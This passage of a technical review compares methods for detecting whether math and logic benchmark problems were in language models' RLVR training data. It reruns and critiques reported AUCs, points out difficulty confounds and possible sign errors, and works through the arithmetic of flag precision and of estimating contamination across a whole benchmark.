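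| Model | LaRA, AUC | 95% interval | True positive rate at 5% false positives | LaRA with Self-Critique, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.49–0.77 | 19% | 0.73 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.69–0.91 | 46% | 0.47 |
| Olmo | 0.54 | 0.39–0.69 | 4% | 0.50 |

Only the LIMR interval excludes 0.5. On Eurus, perplexity and Self-Critique had higher AUCs than LaRA, so the abstract's claim that LaRA consistently improves on output-based methods is too strong. The true positive rates are even less certain, because 30 non-members allow only one false alarm at this limit. For Eurus, the bootstrap interval runs from 3% to 44%.

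The members were also easier than the non-members before reinforcement learning began. Given five attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 8 of the 30 Eurus members but only 1 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems. The hidden states could therefore reflect how hard the problems are, or which contest problems the base model memorised in pre-training. Dai and colleagues guard against a related problem with a blind baseline, which tries to predict membership from the text alone.

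A second experiment controls for the source. Gwak and colleagues trained Eurus and LIMR further with GRPO and tested them on the logic puzzles from Tao and colleagues' benchmark, where members and non-members are of the same kind. Each cell gives the AUC after one pass through the training data and then after two:

| Puzzle and score | Eurus | LIMR |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, LaRA | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
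| Knights and Knaves, LaRA with Self-Critique | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| SAT, LaRA | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| SAT, LaRA with Self-Critique | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.60 |

All eight AUCs for LaRA alone are above 0.6, which is much better evidence than the AIME comparison. The LIMR results are surprisingly high after one pass, given that the model wrote only four answers per problem on each pass, and they did not improve after the second. The results do not include an AUC from just before this training, which would show whether the two sets of puzzles already differed.

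### Which parts of the score matter

On the released LIMR model, the size of the shift alone had an AUC of 0.75, its direction 0.71 and the spread across paraphrases 0.60. Combining all three raised the AUC to 0.80. The combination brought no clear benefit on the three Eurus checkpoints, where direction alone had AUCs of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74, compared with 0.63, 0.68 and 0.70 for the combined score. The main results and the ablation list the Eurus checkpoints in different orders, so the labels in one of them are probably wrong.

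Replacing the blank with another change, such as a new number, a renamed variable or an irrelevant sentence, gave AUCs between 0.56 and 0.69. The number of blanks seems to matter more. On Eurus, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one blank to 0.77 with three, then fell to 0.69 with four. With so few problems, chance could explain much of this variation. The choice of layers hardly mattered on LIMR, where the early, middle and late layers each gave an AUC of about 0.8.

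The combined score gives Self-Critique a weight of 0.65 and LaRA a weight of 0.35. This worked best on Eurus, where both detectors provided some signal. On LIMR, Self-Critique was close to guessing, so giving it any weight made detection worse. The two scores have a correlation of only −0.16, so they measure different things. But an auditor would need labelled examples from the same model to know whether combining them helps.

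### Does exposure make the shifts more aligned or less?

The name "directional collapse" suggests that exposed questions all shift in the same direction when information is missing. LaRA's score depends on this idea, since it wrongly flagged the AIME 2026 problem for an unusually high directional value. But the appendix reports lower alignment for members than for non-members in both Eurus and LIMR.

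The appendix gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by their standard deviation. For LIMR, d is between −0.85 and −1.25 in every group of layers. If the values were normally distributed with equal variance, a random member would have higher alignment than a random non-member only 19% to 27% of the time, so a detector that treated high alignment as a sign of exposure would have an AUC of 0.19 to 0.27. In the ablation, direction alone has an AUC of 0.66 to 0.76, which is roughly what a detector would get by treating low alignment as the sign of exposure.

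The appendix may contain a sign error, or the code may reverse the direction or use the absolute value of a deviation. The discussion of Eurus does not settle the question, because one passage reports a d of about −0.65 in the late layers after two passes and another describes the members' alignment as strongly positive in the deeper layers.

The third measure has the same problem. In LIMR, members had higher RSI than non-members (d of about 0.40 to 0.45 after two passes). By the formula, this means their paraphrases were more spread out, but the text describes it as growing invariance. In Eurus, members had lower RSI, which one passage describes as flexibility, although the formula implies the opposite. One version of the abstract reports "enhanced local rigidity" in contaminated samples, while the version on the ICML website reports "unstable local variability".

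Only the size of the shift differed in a consistent direction, with blanking shifting the hidden states of members more than those of non-members in both models. Even this does not clearly indicate memorisation. A model that has memorised a question might fill in the blank from memory, which should make the shift smaller, but its hidden states might also change sharply when familiar text is disrupted, which would make the shift larger. Similarly, a small spread across paraphrases could mean that the model is rigid or that it correctly represents their shared meaning.

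LaRA's results therefore support only the claim that exposed questions can produce different hidden states from unexposed ones. They do not show that exposure makes a model's representations collapse or become rigid. An auditor should fix the direction of each measure on labelled examples, then test it on separate ones, because choosing the direction on the test set would inflate the AUC.

### Tracing recalled answers through the layers

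Researchers can also test whether a model recalls an answer by changing its internal computation and checking whether the answer changes. Wu and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the layers that retrieve the stored answers. They tested both that model and a version trained by RLVR with spurious rewards, which do not depend on good reasoning.

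They first measured perplexity during training with deliberately wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct final answers fell while that of the full text rose, which they call the perplexity paradox. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. A likelihood test on the final answer alone might therefore detect a signal that a test on the full text misses.

They then called a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, and "stable" if it was right both times. Several methods pointed to layers 18 to 20:

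- In activation patching, they copied internal values from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Copying the output of the MLPs (the part of each layer thought to store much of a model's knowledge) worked better than copying the attention heads, which move information between tokens.
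- A linear probe on the hidden states separated leaked from stable questions best at layer 20.
- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to earlier hidden states to see which token each would predict. In one example, a first signal for the right answer appeared at layer 19, and a much stronger one at layer 23.

Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that later layers adapt the signal for output. To test this, they put the base model's MLP weights back into parts of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on leaked questions:

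| Model | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Base model | 78 | 50 |

Accuracy on stable questions hardly changed, and accuracy on leaked questions from the newer LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. The resets therefore mainly affected questions that the model had probably seen. They are weaker evidence that layers 18 to 20 play a special role, because the first reset covers three layers and the second only two. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points per layer in the first reset and 3 in the second. On Minerva, it fell by 5.3 and 5 points per layer, respectively.

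The last row also casts doubt on the label "leaked". The base model supposedly got these questions wrong, yet it answers 78% of the MATH-500 ones correctly in this test. It could probably solve many of them most of the time and happened to miss them once. RLVR may have made the model more reliable on those questions without causing it to retrieve stored answers.

The logit-lens example is open to the same objection. The problem is to find a + b when −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 has the solution a < x < b. In the successful attempt, the model derived a = −1 and b = 5 and answered 4. In the failed attempt, it did not add 1 to the upper bound, so it got b = 4 and answered 3. Yan and colleagues interpret the continued internal signal for "4" in the failed attempt as the memorised answer, but 4 is also the wrong value of b that the model had just computed.

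They also scaled the activity of selected MLP neurons. At layer 18, suppressing ten neurons lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling them had no consistent effect on a clean benchmark. The accuracy changes are small, and the method for choosing the neurons uses the right answer to each question.

Finally, they turned the finding into an audit. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and the audit halves the activity of 50 neurons if the score is high enough. If a right answer then becomes wrong, they infer that it depended on a shortcut. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the trained model's right answers became wrong. It flagged none of 30 AIME 2025 problems or 100 LiveMathBench problems.

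The probe clearly distinguishes these MATH-500 questions from newer problems, though it may partly be detecting the benchmark's style. The 19 lost answers are less conclusive because the trained model had answered all 128 questions correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. Halving the activity of 50 random neurons on the same questions would show how much of the loss is specific to the chosen neurons.

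The pattern also appeared in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, where resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B had a similar logit-lens pattern, but activation patching did not single out its middle layers.

These experiments used spurious rewards, and ordinary RLVR may change a model in other ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K at 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They inserted arithmetic errors into the model's working and trained linear probes to detect them from the hidden states. For the main type of error, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across checkpoints, so RLVR did not noticeably change how the model represented errors. Another probe distinguished early from late checkpoints with an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer token, but performed close to chance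 at the reasoning steps.

If larger models behave the same way, LaRA may be measuring at unhelpful token positions, because it averages over the question's tokens. But the OLMo model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, and the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the comparison would miss any earlier change.

### What these methods require

LaRA and the audit by Yan and colleagues both need the model's weights, so neither works on models available only through a commercial interface. LaRA also needs a clean reference set, which is as hard to match for difficulty as the one Self-Critique needs.

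LaRA does not need the model to write answers, but the model must process 42 texts for each suspect question when LaRA uses five similar questions and five paraphrases of each blanked version (six questions, six blanked versions and 30 paraphrases). It also requires the calls to GPT-4o-mini that produce these texts. Yan and colleagues' resets also require the checkpoint from before RLVR.

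## How the probes compare across models

Researchers chose the models and problems for their own probe's main test, so the AUCs they report are hard to compare across papers. Later papers help because they rerun older probes as baselines. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 detectors on OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish all the training data.

The table combines these results. Its first two rows list what each probe needs and how much work it takes per problem. Zhang and colleagues measured the times on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (ORZ). The other rows give AUCs, and a dash means the probe was not run in the paper.

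| | Perplexity | CDD | Self-Critique | Min-kNN | LaRA | DIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Token probabilities | Text only | Token probabilities | Text only | Weights, clean examples | Token probabilities, earlier checkpoint, checker, labelled examples |
| Cost per problem | 1 answer (1.43 s) | About 50 answers (4.29 s) | 2 answers (2.22 s) | 32 answers (6.65 s) | 42 texts to read | 16 answers |
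| Tao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, four problem sets | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues: DeepSeek-Math-7B, four problem sets | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: JustRL-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: ORZ-7B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: SimpleRL-32B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.76 | – | – |
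| Zhang and colleagues: ProRL-1.5B, mathematics | 0.40 | – | 0.75 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: ProRL-1.5B, code | 0.36 | – | 0.47 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen and DeepSeek-Math, logic puzzles | 0.44–0.59 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.43–0.54 | 0.57–0.80 | – | – |
| Gwak and colleagues: Eurus | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.70 | – | 0.63 | – |
| Gwak and colleagues: LIMR | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 | – | 0.80 | – |
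| Gwak and colleagues: Olmo | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.42 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Gwak and colleagues: Eurus and LIMR, logic puzzles | – | – | 0.46–0.66 | – | 0.62–0.82 | – |
| Liu and colleagues: four Qwen2.5 models | 0.50–0.57 | – | – | – | – | 0.71–0.84 |
| Shi and colleagues: OLMo 2, four sizes | 0.61–0.68 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.44–0.50 | – | – | – |

Perplexity is calculated on the model's own answer, except in the OLMo 2 row, where it is calculated on the training text. The OLMo 2 figures for perplexity and CDD also include SFT data. The table omits tests that alter the problem, because they measure a drop in accuracy, and CoDeC, because it ranks whole datasets.

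Min-kNN, LaRA and DIBA have the best results, but the only results for each come from the researchers who introduced it. None of them ran two of the three probes on the same model, so the table does not rank the three. Self-Critique also did well in its original paper, but other groups have since had much less success with it.

### Rerunning Self-Critique

The clearest disagreement is on the logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models as Tao and colleagues on the same kinds of puzzle, and Gwak and colleagues later used those puzzles with two other models:

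| Self-Critique AUC | Knights and Knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Gwak and colleagues, Eurus, after one and two passes | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.60 |
| Gwak and colleagues, LIMR, after one and two passes | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.48 |

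The gap between the first two papers is probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of puzzles. Each test has 50 members and 50 non-members, so by Hanley and McNeil's formula the difference between two AUCs has a standard error of about 0.08. A single drop of 0.09 could easily be due to chance, but all four AUCs fell, by 0.16 on average. If the four comparisons were independent, this average would have a standard error of 0.04, a quarter of the drop. They are not fully independent, because both models were tested on the same puzzles, but a drop this large would be unlikely by chance even with only two independent comparisons.

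Differences between training runs are a more plausible cause. The two papers report the same learning rate, batch size, answer limits and number of answers per problem, but runs with identical settings can still produce different models because each model learns from answers it samples at random. The test puzzles may also differ, since Zhang and colleagues generated extra ones to serve as non-members.

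Other probes also gave different results in the two papers. On SAT, perplexity's AUC for DeepSeek-Math fell from 0.64 to 0.44, while Min-K%++'s AUC for Qwen rose from 0.31 to 0.52. Changes this large in both directions suggest that the models or puzzles differed, not just how each group ran Self-Critique. Neither paper repeats a training run, so neither shows how much an AUC varies between runs. That variation could be as large as the effect Self-Critique is meant to detect.

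The amount of exposure does not explain the gap. In both papers, each member puzzle appeared three times in training, with eight answers each time. For Eurus, more exposure did not clearly raise the AUC, which was slightly lower on Knights and Knaves after two passes than after one.

Response length might contribute, because Zhang and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which can change both parts of the Self-Critique score. If a model's two answers would have run to 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, the length ratio should be 0.5, but after the cut it is 1. The cut also removes the later parts of both answers from the entropy comparison. This would matter only if puzzle answers often run past 1,024 tokens. The paper's default sampling temperature is 0.7. If Zhang and colleagues also used this setting for Self-Critique, it would have weakened the probe, which works best with no randomness.

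On released models, the AUC varies even more. Gwak and colleagues report 0.70 on Eurus, with a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.83, and 0.44 on LIMR, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.59. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two tests used the same 30 non-members but different members, which could explain the gap. However, Eurus also had the higher AUC in all four puzzle comparisons, where both models had the same kind of members. Some difference in how the models were trained therefore probably matters, though the experiments do not identify it.

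The Eurus results after further training are unreliable. In the main table, Self-Critique's AUC is 0.58 after one more pass and 0.78 after two. The table of bootstrap intervals gives 0.68 and 0.70 for the same checkpoints. The values should match, because both tables give the AUC for the full set of 60 problems. Going by the main table, the signal first weakened and then grew much stronger, but going by the bootstrap table, it hardly changed.

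The best later result for Self-Critique is an AUC of 0.75, on the mathematics data of ProRL-1.5B, an NVIDIA model with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the interval is 0.68 to 0.82, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Long training may have given the model enough exposure to produce a clear signal, but the AUC on the same model's programming data was only 0.47. In the mathematics test, Self-Critique may have detected a difference in difficulty rather than membership, because the members came from the training set and the non-members all came from BeyondAIME, a collection of very hard contest problems.

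Shi and colleagues provide the best-controlled test on released models. They ran Self-Critique on OLMo 2's RLVR data and on its direct preference optimisation data, with carefully matched non-members. The AUCs were 0.46, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.48 for the 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter models. Across the eight models in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the average AUC was 0.51. An auditor should therefore expect Self-Critique to do little better than guessing on a new model, unless a test with known members shows otherwise.

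### Why perplexity sometimes works

RLVR should leave little trace in likelihood scores, and Dai and colleagues found almost none in their controlled experiment. Yet perplexity has an AUC of 0.72 on ORZ and SimpleRL and 0.73 on LIMR. Zhang and colleagues and Gwak and colleagues together tested nine released models, and perplexity beat Self-Critique on all except Eurus and ProRL.

One explanation is that the members are easier problems. A model usually answers an easy problem with more confidence, which lowers the perplexity of its answer whether or not it trained on the problem.

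Gwak and colleagues' data allow a simple check. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 26.7% of the Eurus members (8 of 30) and 3.3% of the non-members (1 of 30). Suppose an auditor ranks the problems only by whether this earlier model solved them:

1. There are 30 × 30 = 900 ways to pair a member with a non-member.
2. In 8 × 29 = 232 pairs, the model solved the member but not the non-member.
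3. In 22 × 1 = 22 pairs, it solved the non-member but not the member.
4. The other 646 pairs are ties, which count as half.
5. The AUC is (232 + 323)/900 = 0.62.

This score contains no information about the reinforcement learning, but it does almost as well as LaRA, which had an AUC of 0.63 on Eurus. In the LIMR test, the earlier model solved 6 of 30 members and none of the non-members, for an AUC of 0.60. Whether a model solves a problem is a crude measure of its difficulty, so a finer measure might better separate members from non-members.

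Gwak and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token of each correct answer when it came straight after the problem. In LIMR, this was 0.44 nats higher for members than for non-members. The gap was already 0.37 nats in the earlier model, before reinforcement learning, so most of it did not come from LIMR's training.

Differences in difficulty probably affect Zhang and colleagues' tests too. The members came from each model's training data, while the 300 non-members comprised 60 problems from AIME, 100 from BeyondAIME, 100 from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH and only 40 from MATH-500. Perplexity averaged 0.67 on the four released models in the main comparison but only 0.53 on the logic puzzles, where members and non-members were of the same kind. Min-kNN fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.68, so it seems to depend less on the difference in source. The models trained on puzzles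 also differed in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

Paraphrasing the DAPO training problems raised the AUC of perplexity slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. This is consistent with the AUC reflecting a difference in difficulty, since a paraphrased problem is about as hard as the original.

Two results do not fit this explanation. On Olmo, perplexity had an AUC of 0.49, although the non-members were the same AIME 2026 problems as for LIMR. On ProRL's mathematics data, its AUC was 0.40, although BeyondAIME problems are very hard. Therefore, difficulty does not affect perplexity in the same way in every model.

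The direction of the perplexity results is also unclear. Perplexity and Min-K% usually rank answers in nearly the same order, because a few unlikely tokens account for most of an answer's loss. Their AUCs should therefore be similar, and in Shi and colleagues' tests they average 0.65 and 0.66. But in the three papers on RLVR probes, the two AUCs usually add up to about 1. They are 0.72 and 0.28 on SimpleRL, and 0.73 and 0.26 on LIMR.

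This pattern would arise if the researchers' code counted high token probabilities as evidence of membership for one score and against it for the other. If the perplexity figures follow the usual rule, the model was more confident on members, which is consistent with members being easier. If the Min-K% figures do instead, the model was less confident on members, and the difficulty explanation fails. The published AUCs are not enough to tell which case is true, so anyone who uses perplexity on an RLVR model should first check whether known members score higher or lower than non-members.

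On GSM8K problems from OLMo 2's mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction on selected text, Recall had an AUC of 0.10, meaning it usually ranked problems the model had trained on (members) below those it had not. Recall is based on the assumption that an unfamiliar prefix disturbs the model more on members. Shi and colleagues explain that GSM8K problems have such a fixed format that the prefix acted as a worked example and improved the predictions for members instead.

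### Blind baselines and matched problems

A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members by reading the test problems, without querying the model under test. If it succeeds, a detector with a similar AUC may be using the same differences in the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports that simple blind classifiers reliably separate the two groups in existing evaluations, and concludes that those evaluations cannot be trusted.

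Shi and colleagues designed their benchmark to remove such differences:

1. They take non-members from the same source as the training data, such as a held-out part of the same dataset.
2. They break each candidate into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and reject it if 20% or more of these occur anywhere in the training data.
3. They choose members that match the non-members in number, total length and word frequencies, and also in date and quality where they can measure these.
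4. They train a blind classifier on word counts. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of data.

On this benchmark, the best method that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of only 0.68. This method, one of the oldest detectors, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. The best supervised method also reached 0.68 when trained on the same kind of data, but fell to 0.61 when trained on other kinds.

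Poor matching can also hide a signal, and the same mismatch can make one detector look much better and another much worse. Shi and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark with randomly chosen members. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of the compression-based score fell by 0.31.

Their results on mathematics seem to contradict the claim that likelihood fails on RLVR data. The more effective detectors, nearly all based on likelihood, had an average AUC of 0.90 on GSM8K problems from OLMo 2's RLVR data and 0.74 on MATH problems. But OLMo 2 had already trained on GSM8K problems during mid-training, so the detectors may be picking up that earlier exposure. Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of RLVR better by comparing the same model before and after it, and they found no such signal.

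Word counts do not measure how hard a problem is. Two problems about triangles may use the same words even if a model always solves one and never solves the other. Researchers should therefore also report how well the success rate before reinforcement learning separates the two groups. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the groups had nearly equal success rates before training.

A simpler remedy is to take both groups from one source, though a small random split can still be uneven. Liu and colleagues took all their main test problems from the MATH test set, and Wang and colleagues randomly split each of six benchmarks. The logic puzzles serve the same purpose.

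### What a flag is worth

A detector that works can still be wrong about most of the problems it flags. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 problems, of which 100 were in the training data. The detector catches 30% of those at a false positive rate of 5%, which is better than most results for RLVR probes. It correctly flags 30 problems and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clean ones, so only 40% of the 75 flagged problems were in the training data.

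In general, if a share π of the problems are members, the detector catches a share t of them, and the false positive rate is f, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With t = 0.30 and f = 0.05, the result depends heavily on how many members there are:

| Members among 1,000 problems | Members flagged | Clean problems flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
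| 10 | 3 | about 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 500 | 150 | 25 | 86% |

Most of these tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. An auditor would find it much harder to identify the exposed problems in a benchmark that has few of them, and AUC would not show this because it does not depend on the share of members.

A stricter cut-off helps if the false positive rate is as low as reported. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison with older detectors, DIBA's highest true positive rate was 15.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would flag about 15 members and one clean problem among the same 1,000 problems. But the test was small, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.2%, in which case DIBA would flag 11 clean problems and only about 58% of its flags would be correct.

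Requiring two probes to agree might also help. If two detectors each caught 30% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, both would flag 9 of the 100 members and about 2 of the 900 clean problems. But their errors are probably related, since DIBA and Min-kNN, for example, can both wrongly flag easy problems.

### Scoring a whole benchmark

An auditor often needs to know only whether a benchmark was in the training data, not which of its problems were. Counting the flagged problems can be enough to find this out, even when most of the flags are wrong.

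Take the same 1,000 problems. If none were in the training data, the detector would flag about 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9. With 100 members it flags about 75, which is 3.6 standard deviations more. The auditor can then estimate the share of exposed problems:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.075 - 0.05}{0.30 - 0.05} = 0.10.$$

The estimate is rough because the number of flags varies by about 8 from sample to sample, which gives a 95% interval of about 40 to 160 exposed problems. The method hardly works on a small benchmark. If 3 of 30 AIME problems were members, the auditor would expect 2.25 flags, compared with 1.5 if none were. Comparing average scores uses more information than counting flags, but it also needs many problems when the detector is weak.

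The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate on this benchmark is exactly 5%. If the auditor set the cut-off on harder problems and the true rate on the benchmark is 7.5%, the detector would flag 75 of 1,000 clean problems, the same number as in the contaminated case. Testing more problems would make this wrong conclusion look more certain without correcting it.

Whole-benchmark scores therefore need well-matched comparison problems even more than scores for single problems do.

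An auditor who has the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning can run the same probe on it. If the benchmark's scores were already unusual then, unusual scores after training are weak evidence that the benchmark was in the RLVR data. This check works for Min-kNN, Self-Critique and DIBA.

### Models that remain untested

None of the papers in the table tests a leading commercial model. The largest models tested have 32 billion parameters, and most of the RLVR tests use models built on Qwen. Liu and colleagues used only Qwen models, partly because they respond better to RLVR than Llama models do.

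The results so far do not show that exposure becomes easier to detect as models grow. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which also cover pre-training data, the average AUC of methods that use no labelled examples rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but was only 0.61 at 32 billion. Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between their 3B and 7B models.

Outsiders could run text-only probes such as Min-kNN on a commercial model, but they could not calculate an AUC without knowing which problems were in its reinforcement learning data. They can use newly written problems as non-members, but they have no confirmed members. The developer could provide a list of training problems or run the probe itself and publish the results.

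The probes are also largely untested on long answers, which Zhang and colleagues cut short, and on tasks other than mathematics and logic. Nearly all the AUCs in the table come from those two areas, and both Self-Critique and Min-kNN did worse on ProRL's programming data than on its mathematics data. Liu and colleagues did not test DIBA on programming because their training on programming tasks was unstable.
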